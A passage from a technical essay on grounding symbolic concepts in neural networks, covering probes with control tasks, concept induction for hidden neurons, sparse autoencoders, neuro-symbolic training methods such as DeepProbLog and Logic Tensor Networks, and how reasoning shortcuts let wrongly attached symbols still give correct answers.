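John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much probes that read grammar from language models rely on memorisation. A control task gives each word a fixed random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe and a small neural network recognised parts of speech about equally well, but the neural network was much better at the random labels. Its success on parts of speech was therefore weaker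 evidence that the language model represented them in a readable form.

For the junction, an operator could take photographs from 40 junctions, give each junction a random label, and train the same kind of probe to predict that label from new photographs of the same places. A high score would show that the probe can recognise a place and recall its label, so it might be doing the same for `pedestrian`, since some junctions are busier than others. The open-roofed cars provided a similar check in the train experiment. Although they were plainly visible in the drawings, the mapping networks could not learn to detect them from 800 examples, so the high scores on other concepts probably reflect something the classifiers had computed.

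Control tasks don't distinguish between two concepts when the network represents both. A probe for people on zebra crossings would score 97% on `pedestrian` and badly on the random labels, so its selectivity would be high.

### From a neuron to a symbol

A probe can only find concepts that somebody decided to look for. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University instead starts with the network's neurons and searches a very large class hierarchy for their labels. An early sketch of the approach, *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017), used background knowledge to explain a network's classifications and left hidden neurons to future work. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied a method called concept induction to the hidden neurons.

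Their network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and highways, with 86% accuracy on validation images. They tried to label each of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer:

1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and record how strongly each activates the neuron.
2. Put the photographs that reach at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation into a set *P*, and those that reach at most 20% into a set *N*.
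3. Link the photographs to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Annotators had already listed the objects in each photograph, so one that lists a door is linked to the class "door".
4. Search for a class description that fits the photographs in *P* but not those in *N*. The descriptions use description logic, a family of formal languages for defining classes in terms of other classes, so a result can be a single class or a combination such as "road and car".
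5. Rank the descriptions by coverage, which is the number of photographs in *P* that fit plus the number in *N* that don't, divided by the total number in both sets. The top description becomes the proposed label.
6. Search Google Images for the label and check whether the neuron responds to the new pictures.

For neuron 1, the top description was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994, and 165 of 186 new pictures of crosswalks (88.7%) activated the neuron. Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the new pictures of it activated the neuron, and 20 of the 64 neurons met this threshold. On a further set of pictures, all of these 20 neurons except the one labelled "building" responded significantly more strongly to pictures of their own label than to the others.

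The hierarchy provides the vocabulary, but the annotators and Google's search results link the class "crosswalk" to actual crosswalks. Concept induction therefore needs labelled images, as probes do, although it can reuse labels made for another purpose.

Coverage is also a weak guide to the right label. The set *P* is much smaller than *N*, so a description that fits no photograph at all can score close to 1 by correctly excluding everything in *N*. Neuron 58 got the label "plank and casserole" with a coverage of 0.998, but only 3.8% of new pictures of planks and casseroles activated it, about the same as for other pictures. Competing descriptions also often have nearly equal coverage. The third-ranked description for the crosswalk neuron was "bushes", with a coverage of 0.993, and the gap of 0.001 amounts to one or two photographs. About 48% of new pictures of bushes activated the neuron.

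*Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier version of the method with looser cutoffs. It lists the top 50 descriptions for one neuron. Removing duplicates leaves 15 objects, including tables, chairs, lamps, ceilings and windowpanes. The neuron may respond to one of these objects or to furnished rooms in general, and the photographs do little to show which, because the objects tend to appear together.

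### How often the labels mislead

The crosswalk neuron also responded to 28.9% of the pictures Google returned for other labels. Among the confirmed labels, this rate ranged from 16% for "open fireplace and coffee table" to 85% for "central reservation".

A label passes if the neuron is active at all for 80% of the label's pictures. The 2023 description says instead that a neuron responds to a picture if it reaches 80% of its highest activation, but the reported figures contradict this. For neuron 1, that cutoff would be 8.72. Dalal and colleagues report that 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures in the final test reached it, which would make the average activation for all 47 at least 7.98, but the average was 4.17. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, give the same percentages as the share of pictures with any activation above zero, which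 is consistent with the averages. This test is lenient, because a neuron that is active for 85% of all pictures could pass it with many different labels.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler try to reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger activation, or by requiring several neurons with related labels to be active together. Both help considerably, as their results for "skyscraper" show:

| Neurons that must be active | Skyscraper pictures, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Other pictures, above 20% of maximum |
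|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

Using all four neurons makes false alarms rare but misses at least 19% of the skyscrapers. Raising the activation threshold can only increase that share.

They also propose showing users the false-alarm rate as an "error margin". For "buffet", 12.4% of pictures without a buffet push neuron 62 above 20% of its maximum, and they conclude that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This confuses the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the neuron with the share of detections that are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet. The neuron responds to at most 84 of these and to about 1,225 of the other 9,900, so about 94% of its detections would be wrong. To judge a detection,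 a user also needs to know how common buffets are.

Some of the margins also failed to hold for other images. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler checked them on 1,050 images from the collection used to train the network, after paying people to complete the annotations. At the 20% threshold, the false-alarm rate rose from 12.4% to 25.8% for "buffet" and from 6.8% to 16.4% for "crosswalk". The rate was significantly lower than the stated margin for 15 of the 33 labels. A combined test also supported the margins, but it included only labels that had already passed individually.

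### Other sources of labels

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) compared concept induction on the same 64 neurons with two methods that use models with broad knowledge of images or language. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to choose labels from 20,000 common English words, and needs no annotations. The other method gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, lists of the objects in strongly and weakly activating photographs and asked what distinguished the two groups. The researchers also trained a linear classifier for every proposed label, confirmed or not, on the activations of the whole layer.

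| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Of these, passed the further test | Distinct confirmed labels | Mean accuracy of linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 91.5% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 | 87.6% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 | 91.6% |

GPT-4 labelled the most neurons, while concept induction found the most distinct labels. Dalal and colleagues emphasise the number of distinct labels, which probably matters more to an operator too, since a graph needs different symbols. They also argue that concept induction is easier to trust because anyone can follow how it arrived at a label. They report that its accuracy rises to 96.0% when they keep only its best 22 labels, to match the number from CLIP-Dissect. That comparison is unfair because it sets the best third of one method's labels against all of another's.

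The last column shows that the layer holds more information than its neurons do individually. A linear classifier given all 64 activations could usually detect the 69 concepts that concept induction proposed, even though most of the neurons never got a confirmed label. A search of single neurons can therefore miss a concept that the network represents across many of them.

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi criticize the earlier work for using lists of objects in whole images as its background knowledge and for examining only the last hidden layer. Its labels therefore identify which objects accompany a neuron's activity, but not which visual properties produce it or how this changes from layer to layer.

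The researchers studied networks that classify crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases, and that can often classify an image from its background. On one collection, where random guessing is right 50% of the time, the networks reached 91% accuracy from patches of 20 by 20 pixels that mostly showed little or nothing of the plant. The researchers described each patch with 338 measurements of properties such as texture and edges, divided each measurement into intervals, and put the intervals into a knowledge graph. Concept induction then searched for combinations of intervals that distinguished the patches a neuron responded to from the other patches. A combination passed if, on new patches, the neuron's activation was significantly stronger when the combination was present, with at least a medium effect size.

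The study covered five image collections, five patch positions, four network designs and three depths. Of 105,000 attempts to describe a neuron with one family of measurements, 48,013 produced a testable description, and 13,164 of those (27.4%) passed. The average pass rate fell from 40.2% in middle layers to 12.0% in deep ones. Part of this fall may come from the choice of measurements, because the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families suited which layers, and as a result tested the two most successful families only in middle layers. But the pass rate also fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%, for one texture family that they tested at all three depths.

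These labels address the first criticism but are harder to read. A typical label would be that a certain texture filter's response lies between 0.105 and 0.150, which is exact but unlikely to be among an operator's concepts. The pass rate is also a poor guide to whether a network has learned what it should. It was lowest for cassava leaves, where the networks relied heavily on background, and highest for sugarcane, where they relied on it moderately. Dalal and colleagues add that an association doesn't show that the network uses the property, which would take a different kind of experiment to establish.

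### Extracting the network's own hierarchy

An ontology also contains relations, and a network's relations may differ from the operator's even if all the concepts match. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, extracted a class hierarchy from CLIP so that people could compare it with one they had written. They worry that a model might group cats with dogs because both usually appear indoors, rather than because both are mammals.

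They began with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in the matching experiments. CLIP turns the name of each class into a vector. A clustering algorithm merges the two closest vectors or groups, then the next closest, until it has a tree. Each branching point gets the average of the vectors below it and the name of the closest candidate in ConceptNet, a public graph of general knowledge. To classify a photograph, the method starts at the top of the tree and moves to the nearest branch at each step.

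With the largest version of CLIP tested, the tree classified 92% of photographs correctly, compared with 95% for choosing the nearest class name directly, so it loses little of the information in the vectors. With a smaller version and the bare class name as input, the tree classified only 46% correctly. That tree's first test was whether the object was a vehicle, and its second was whether it was "meat". Putting "a photo of a" before the name raised the accuracy to 67%.

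The model may not have a single hierarchy to extract. Ten classes can form about 34 million different trees with two branches at every fork, and a clustering algorithm will return one of these for any ten vectors, depending on how it measures distance and merges groups. Keser and colleagues write that the best distance measure is unknown, so they tried several and used the settings that scored best on their evaluation metrics, which include agreement with human labels. This is reasonable if the aim is a useful tree. But it makes the result look more human than other trees built from the same vectors, which is a problem when the purpose is to find out how closely the model's hierarchy matches a human one.

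They also tested hierarchies from outside the model by adding the parent classes to each name, as in "animal, pet, cat". Accuracy fell from 95% to 52% with parents from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, and to 54% with parents from GPT-4. They conclude that the model's knowledge conflicts with or lacks parts of these hierarchies, particularly where a parent has a technical name such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". The drop could also mean that CLIP handles oddly worded captions badly. Four extra words at the start of a name can raise accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the test can't easily separate the two explanations.

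### Sparse autoencoders

The neurons of a layer may simply be the wrong units to label. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions:

*h* = ReLU(*Ez* + *e*), *ẑ* = *Dh* + *d*

The encoder *E* turns the representation *z* into a much longer list of numbers *h*, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each number in *h* is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of the decoder *D* is that feature's direction. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features to give *ẑ*, a reconstruction of *z*. Training usually minimises ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + λ Σ|*h*ᵢ|, so that the reconstruction is accurate and few features are active at once. Afterwards, a person or a language model names each feature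 by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines sparse autoencoders with formal ontologies. The method turns each class of an ontology into a text prompt for a language model, records which features become active, and averages their activity over versions of the prompt in several languages to remove the effects of wording. Researchers can then use the averages to find corresponding classes in two ontologies. The researchers note that there is no single correct way to turn a class into a prompt. The method also compares only text with text, so it would show that `pedestrian` has the same meaning in two graphs, but not what corresponds to it in a car's camera network.

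A sparse autoencoder does not always find the same features, which makes it harder to use for grounding a graph. Many decompositions can reconstruct a representation equally well. If *z* = *Dh*, then *z* = (*DA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) for any invertible matrix *A*, so different directions (the columns of *D*) and different activities (the entries of *h*) can give exactly the same sum. Training therefore relies on the preference for few active features to choose among the decompositions, and the resulting features may not be the ones the operator wants.

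Suppose a network represents a person as a unit vector *u*, a zebra crossing as a unit vector *v* at right angles to *u*, and a person on a zebra crossing as *u* + *v*. An autoencoder with the two features *u* and *v* reconstructs every scene perfectly, and so does one with a third feature that points along *u* + *v*. For a person on a zebra crossing, the sum of activities is 2 in the first autoencoder but only √2, about 1.41, in the second, so training favors the second. Its feature *u* responds only to people who are not on a zebra crossing. Someone who looked at the images that activate this feature most would see people and call it `pedestrian`, and the symbol would then be inactive for everyone on a crossing. Researchers call this feature absorption.

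Real autoencoders show comparable instability. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same network and data found different features when only their random starting points differed. Two autoencoders trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B each had about 131,000 features and shared only 30% of them. An older training method gave more stable results. Patrick Leask and colleagues, also in 2025, found that larger autoencoders both add features that smaller ones miss and split existing features into finer ones. The researchers could also break features down further, for example separating a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". It is therefore hard to say what size of autoencoder would list the network's real concepts.

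In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether a network's internal workings have only one valid explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Some methods first isolate the part of a network that produces a behaviour and then interpret it, much as concept induction starts with a neuron. Others start with a proposed algorithm and look for a place in the network that implements it, as a probe does with a concept. Both approaches gave multiple answers. Several parts of one network could reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could fit the same network. These tests were stricter than measuring a probe's accuracy, since the second group of methods also checked the effects of changing the activations.

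Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a full list of what the network uses. This is sensible for someone who wants to understand or steer a network and can name its features afterwards, but less satisfactory for an operator with a finished graph, whose axioms already specify what must follow when `pedestrian` is true. Two decompositions may predict the network's behaviour equally well and still differ on whether `pedestrian` applies to a person on a zebra crossing, so the operator needs labelled scenes of that kind to choose between them.

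## Training a network through the graph's rules

Probes and concept induction both need labelled images. For a driving agent, labelling every symbol in every image takes a lot of work, while a record of what good drivers did at each junction is easy to collect. Many researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, therefore leave the symbols unlabelled. They have the network predict the symbols, use the graph's rules to derive an answer from them, and train the network until the answers are right. They hope the network will get the answers right only if it uses the symbols with their intended meanings.

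*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. A concept extractor, a trained network that serves as the grounding map, takes an input *x* and returns a probability for each combination of symbols *c*. An inference layer then applies the rules *K* to obtain the answer *y*. In the junction example, *c* consists of `pedestrian` and `red_light`, since the third axiom determines `green_light`, and *y* is `stop` or `go`. Each training example pairs an image with the correct *y*, without labels for *c*. Training changes the whole extractor, whereas training a probe leaves the original network unchanged.

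The designs differ mainly in how an error in the answer changes the symbols.

### Probabilistic logic

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a logic programming language so that neural networks can supply the probabilities of some of its predicates. Their standard test is addition. The system sees two images of handwritten digits and learns only from their sum, while a rule states how the sum follows from the digits. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the symbol combinations that lead to it:

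*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ*c* 1[*K* derives *y* from *c*] · *p*(*c* | *x*)

The bracket equals 1 if the rules derive *y* from *c*, and 0 otherwise. For a sum of 5, it equals 1 for six pairs of digits, from (0, 5) to (5, 0). Training minimises the average of −log *P*(*y* | *x*) over the examples, where *y* is the correct answer for each.

The rules still apply after training. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each possible answer to a new input and returns the most probable one. Answers that contradict the rules have probability zero.

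### One training step

Suppose that a person is crossing while the light is green, so the correct answer is `stop`. The extractor gives `red_light` a probability *r* = 0.9 and `pedestrian` a probability *q* = 0.2, two values that Marconato and colleagues also use in an example. If the two symbols are independent, as many of these systems assume, then:

*P*(`stop`) = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92

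To improve the extractor, training needs the derivative of this probability with respect to *r* and *q*. DeepProbLog computes it alongside the probability itself. Every quantity is a pair, consisting of a value and a list of its derivatives. Adding two pairs adds their parts, and multiplying them follows the product rule from calculus, (*a*, *a*′) × (*b*, *b*′) = (*ab*, *b a*′ + *a b*′). There are two ways to arrive at `stop`:

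- The light is red: (0.9, [1, 0])
- The light is not red, but somebody is crossing: (0.1, [−1, 0]) × (0.2, [0, 1]) = (0.02, [−0.2, 0.1])
- Total: (0.92, [0.8, 0.1])

The derivative is 0.8 for `red_light` and 0.1 for `pedestrian`, so training pushes up the wrong symbol's probability eight times as hard as the right one's. Manhaeve and colleagues give an example with the same ratio, in which a player wins if either of two coins comes up heads or a ball is red. When the coins' probabilities of heads are 0.9 and 0.2, the derivatives are 0.4 and 0.05.

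Each symbol's derivative is the probability that the other symbol is false, because the answer depends on a symbol only when the other is false. Most of the credit for a correct answer therefore goes to the symbol to which the extractor already assigns the higher probability. The imbalance is smaller inside the network, which computes each probability by applying the function σ to a score, as a linear probe does. The derivative for the `red_light` score is 4.5 times the derivative for the `pedestrian` score, which is the ratio of the two probabilities.

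Repeating the step makes things worse, because as *r* approaches 1, the derivative for `pedestrian`, 1 − *r*, approaches zero, so `pedestrian` may never activate. Other images don't correct this. An empty road with a green light has the answer `go`, which lowers both symbols' probabilities for similar scenes. But the answer is `stop` whenever a person is crossing, so no image penalises `red_light` for responding to people. If the extractor had started with the two probabilities swapped, the same arithmetic would have strengthened the right symbol.

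### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned the rules into a penalty. If a network gives symbol *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the penalty is, up to a constant factor:

*L*(*K*, *p*) = −log Σ*c* satisfying *K* ( Π*c*ᵢ=1 *p*ᵢ · Π*c*ᵢ=0 (1 − *p*ᵢ) )

The sum is the probability that the rules would hold if one drew each symbol at random with its own probability. The penalty is zero when the network is certain of a combination that satisfies the rules. Training minimises the network's ordinary loss plus this penalty multiplied by a weight.

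A network can learn unlabelled symbols this way if it outputs both the symbols and an answer. The ordinary loss compares the network's answer with the correct one, and the penalty uses the rules to compare the symbols with the correct answer. In the example above, the penalty is −log 0.92, or about 0.083, and it favours `red_light` by the same ratio as DeepProbLog does.

After training, the network answers directly, without applying the rules. This saves time and memory, but its answers can break the rules. Xu and colleagues trained one network to find shortest paths on a 4-by-4 grid, and the penalty raised the share of valid paths in its output from 7.0% to 69.9%. For a network that ranked people's preferences among types of sushi, the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. These are large improvements, but failure rates this high would be hard to accept for a safety rule.

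*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) adds that the semantic loss is confined to propositional logic, which has no variables. DeepProbLog has them, so a single rule can define the sister of anyone's father as that person's aunt. In propositional logic, the rule has to be repeated for every combination of people.

### Logic Tensor Networks

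*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Its predicates are typed, and each is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the numerical features of its arguments to a degree of truth. Arithmetic replaces the logical connectives. By default, "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*.

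Statements about all or some members of a class need a kind of average. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to business records such as loan applications, uses these formulas for *n* cases with degrees of truth *u*ᵢ:

- "For all": 1 − ( (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *u*ᵢ)ᵐ )^(1/*m*)
- "There exists": ( (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢᵐ )^(1/*m*)

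A larger *m* makes "for all" stricter. With *m* = 2 and truth degrees of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, "for all" comes to 0.7, while the ordinary average is 0.77. A rule with a few exceptions can therefore still be mostly true, which suits default axioms like Cyc's.

Training minimises 1 minus the average degree to which the rules are true when the correct answers are filled in. In the pedestrian example, "`pedestrian` or `red_light`" is true to degree 0.92, and the derivatives are again 0.8 for `red_light` and 0.1 for `pedestrian`. Choosing different arithmetic may not help. If "or" takes the larger of the two values, the derivatives are 1 for `red_light` and 0 for `pedestrian`.

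The degree of truth also depends on a rule's wording. If `red_light` has degree 0.9, then "`red_light` or `red_light`" has degree 0.99, though the two mean the same thing. In probabilistic logic, both would have the value 0.9. Two graphs with equivalent axioms can therefore train a network differently.

After training, the system takes the most probable symbols and chooses the answer that comes closest to satisfying the rules. Marconato and colleagues note that its outputs can still violate the rules if the most probable symbols already do, for example if `red_light` and `green_light` are both on.

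### Abductive learning

Abductive learning, which *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) describes in an early form, works backwards from the correct answer to labels for the symbols:

1. Take the extractor's most probable symbols, *c̄*.
2. Find every combination of symbols from which the rules derive the correct answer.
3. Choose the combination *ĉ* that is closest to *c̄* by some measure of distance *d*.
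4. Train the extractor on *ĉ* as though a person had supplied it.

Among the *c*′ from which *K* derives *y*, *ĉ* is the one that minimises *d*(*c̄*, *c*′). Training then maximises log *p*(*ĉ* | *x*).

In the pedestrian example, the extractor's most probable symbols are `red_light` on and `pedestrian` off. The rules derive `stop` from these symbols, so the closest acceptable combination is the one the extractor already has, and it becomes the training label. Training then lowers the probability of `pedestrian` from 0.2, whereas DeepProbLog would at least have raised it slightly.

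If the extractor had instead turned both symbols off, the distance might not distinguish between the two possible corrections. The rules derive `stop` if either symbol is on, so each correction changes just one symbol. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) observes that the set of acceptable combinations is often large, and attributes unstable training to its size and structure.

The rules also run after training, when they derive the answer from the extractor's symbols. Designers can use any reasoning program, since the method never needs the derivative of a rule. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that several newer probabilistic methods share this advantage, though many people assume the symbolic part must be differentiable.

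### Larger rule sets

With *k* true-or-false symbols, the sum in the DeepProbLog formula covers 2ᵏ combinations, or more than a billion for 30 symbols. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss reduce the work by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially.

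*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the whole circuit. It fixes one symbol at a time and stops exploring as soon as the answer is settled. At the junction, once `red_light` is true the answer is `stop`, whatever the value of `pedestrian`. The method can also stop early with guaranteed bounds. In the pedestrian example, examining only that branch is enough to show that *P*(`stop`) lies between 0.9 and 1.

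They tested it on sums of longer handwritten numbers, again learning only from the sums:

| Digits in each number | Possible readings | DeepProbLog | DPNL, exact | DPNL, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 3 | 10⁶ | timed out | 87% | 86% |
| 4 | 10⁸ | timed out | 83% | 83% |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | timed out | timed out | 72% |

The last result had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs. A-NeSI trains a second neural network to approximate the sum over combinations. It reached 70% on eight digits and took about 0.014 seconds of reasoning per example instead of 1.9, but it gives no guaranteed bounds. DPNL also classified 9-by-9 grids of handwritten digits as valid or invalid Sudokus, a task with 10⁸¹ possible readings. Its accuracy was 76%, compared with 50% for guessing, but it started from a pretrained digit classifier.

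Ontologies are a harder test than addition, which has many possible readings but few rules. In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026), Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari compiled an ontology with 10 classes and 5 relations into a circuit. On a graphics processor, the circuit checked large collections of facts for consistency almost a thousand times faster than two standard reasoning programs, although those programs also handle richer logics. The researchers say their main limitation is compiling larger ontologies. *XLOG* (2026) describes an engine for graphics processors intended for queries over millions of facts.

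Current systems handle added facts much better than added concepts. Lazzari and colleagues' test ontology is far smaller than Cyc. Approximation can make much larger problems manageable in some cases. Marra and colleagues cite work on protein design that replaces the global sum with local calculations during training and handles several thousand interacting amino acids at once. However, approximation may weaken the accuracy or the guarantees.

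### What the designs deliver

Marconato and colleagues list four benefits: these systems learn from raw inputs as other deep networks do, their answers follow the rules, other tasks can reuse their symbols, and people can trace an answer to the symbols that produced it.

The rules can make learning easier. On single-digit addition, DeepProbLog became more accurate than an ordinary network and needed far fewer training steps. Valentin and colleagues trained DPNL on only 330 leaf images from 11 species, with rules that derive the species from the leaf's margin, shape and texture. It identified 81% of new leaves correctly, compared with 43% for DeepProbLog. A leaf counted as correct if the species was right, even if the system got the margin, shape or texture wrong.

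Compliance with the rules is easier to measure. Lazzari and colleagues trained several systems on four synthetic datasets, this time with labels for every class and relation. An ordinary network's outputs were consistent with the ontology in 1% to 31% of cases. The semantic loss raised this to at least 97.8%, and DeepProbLog to at least 99.8%. A semantic probabilistic layer, which builds the rules into the network's output layer, reached 100% by design. But DeepProbLog got every label right in only 2% to 5% of cases, fewer than the ordinary network. That may be partly because the researchers had to rewrite the ontology by hand in DeepProbLog's language. When they supplied the classes and left only the relations to predict, the semantic loss did not clearly improve consistency.

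Formal compliance doesn't require correct grounding. If an extractor set `pedestrian` and `red_light` at random, the inference layer would still never derive `go` with either symbol on. The guarantee covers only the symbols, so it doesn't ensure the safety of people in the road, which is what an operator cares about. Marra and colleagues write that guarantees cover what the user intended only if the specification captures it and the model respects the meaning of the symbols.

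Reusing a network with different rules requires correct grounding. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a digit network on sums of single digits, then, with a small change to the program, used the same network to add three-digit numbers. This worked because the network had learned the digits as intended. If an extractor had learned to turn on `red_light` for pedestrians, a new rule to sound the horn for pedestrians would expose the error.

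Explanations also require symbols to be grounded correctly. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning all let a user see which symbols and rules produced an answer. The semantic loss provides no such record, because the network answers by itself. In the pedestrian example, the record would show that the car stopped because `red_light` was on. This accurately describes the inference layer's calculation, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a description of the street. Training on answers alone does not reliably prevent this, because it also rewards reasoning shortcuts, in which wrongly assigned symbols still yield correct answers.

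## When correct answers leave the symbols wrongly attached

The miswired car at the junction always made the right decision, although all three of its symbols were attached to the wrong conditions. We can count how many such mistakes a graph allows by comparing only truth values. For each scene, let *c*\* be the combination of truth values that the graph's builders intend, and *c* the combination that the concept extractor returns. If the extractor returns the same combination for all scenes with the same *c*\*, then *c* = α(*c*\*) for some function α. For a correct extractor, α leaves every combination unchanged.

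Let β(*c*) be the answer that the rules derive from *c*. The system gets every training example right if β(α(*c*\*)) = β(*c*\*) for each combination *c*\* that occurs in the training data. A reasoning shortcut is an α that meets this condition but changes at least one combination. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derived a formula for the number of shortcuts:

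Σα 1[β(α(*c*\*)) = β(*c*\*) for every *c*\* in the training data] − 1

The bracket equals 1 for each α that keeps all the answers correct and 0 for any other. Subtracting 1 removes the intended α from the count. The formula assumes that an image determines which concepts apply, and that the rules give exactly one answer for each combination of concepts.

### Counting by hand

The survey by Marconato and colleagues works through a small case. An extractor sees a picture of two bits, and the answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. α can send each of the four combinations of bits to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. To keep the answers correct, α must send (0, 0) and (1, 1) each to one of those two, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 choices. The same is true of (0, 1) and (1, 0). So 4 × 4 = 16 maps preserve every answer, and 15 of them are shortcuts.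 In one of these, the first symbol is always 0 and the second is the XOR answer.

A designer can remove most of these shortcuts by having one network process each bit separately. A function of a single bit can keep it, flip it, always return 0 or always return 1. The last two get some answers wrong. Flipping both bits gets every bit wrong but every answer right, so it is the one shortcut that remains.

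The survey's driving rule has three symbols, `green_light`, `red_light` and `pedestrian`, which can be on or off independently, so there are eight combinations. The answer is `go` when only `green_light` is on and `stop` for the other seven combinations. A map from true combinations to predicted ones always gives the correct answer if it leaves the `go` combination unchanged and sends each `stop` combination to any of the seven. There are 7⁷ = 823,543 such maps, and only the one that leaves every combination unchanged attaches the symbols correctly.

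An extra axiom can greatly reduce this number. If exactly one of the lights must be on, only four combinations are left, three of which mean `stop`, so 3³ = 27 maps fit. But 26 of these are shortcuts, and they still include the one that swaps `pedestrian` and `red_light`.

### More data and other designs

The count depends on which combinations occur in the training data, but not on how often. Suppose the drivers' records never include one of the seven `stop` combinations, such as a person crossing at a red light. Then α can map that combination to any of the eight, and 8 × 7⁶ = 941,192 maps fit. Adding scenes of this kind lowers the number to 823,543. More images would not lower it further, because they could only repeat the same eight combinations.

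Switching to another of the training designs doesn't remove these shortcuts either. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all share them. Suppose that an extractor is certain of one combination for each image, and that the rules always derive the correct answer from it:

- DeepProbLog gives the correct answer a probability of 1.
- The semantic loss is −log 1 = 0.
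- In Logic Tensor Networks, the rules are true to degree 1, because fuzzy logic agrees with ordinary logic when every input is exactly 0 or 1.

Training therefore has nothing left to correct in any of the three. The same is true of abductive learning, which keeps the extractor's symbols whenever they give the correct answer.

The designs can behave differently when the extractor is unsure. Suppose a person is crossing on green, and the extractor gives `pedestrian` and `red_light` a probability of 0.5 each. Logic Tensor Networks then make "`pedestrian` or `red_light`" true to degree 0.75. DeepProbLog gives `stop` the same value if it treats the symbols as independent. Training raises this value by increasing the probability of at least one symbol, even without evidence for which one is right. A system that could represent "exactly one of these, with equal probability" would already give `stop`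 a probability of 1, so it could stay undecided without a training penalty. Emile van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2025 that the independence assumption prevents systems from representing this kind of uncertainty.

### When correct answers are enough

Some sets of rules have no shortcuts. Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the count is zero, any extractor that fits the answers perfectly has also learned the intended concepts. As Marconato and colleagues present it, this identifiability theorem rests on four assumptions:

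1. The correct answers depend on the image only through the intended concepts, and they follow the graph's rules.
2. Each image settles which concepts apply.
3. The rules give one answer for each combination of concepts.
4. If the extractor divides its probability between two combinations with different answers, the inference layer is less certain of any answer than it would be if the extractor had chosen the better of the two.

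DeepProbLog and the semantic loss satisfy the fourth assumption, and so do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

The theorem covers more mistakes than the formula counts. For example, an extractor might turn on `pedestrian` for people on zebra crossings and `red_light` for people crossing elsewhere. The car would still stop every time, but no α of the kind in the formula describes this extractor, because it treats scenes with the same *c*\* differently. Under the theorem's assumptions, such mistakes are possible only if the count is above zero.

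But the guarantee covers only the kinds of image that occur in training. If everyone in the training images is on a zebra crossing, even a count of zero would not rule out a detector that recognizes only people on zebra crossings.

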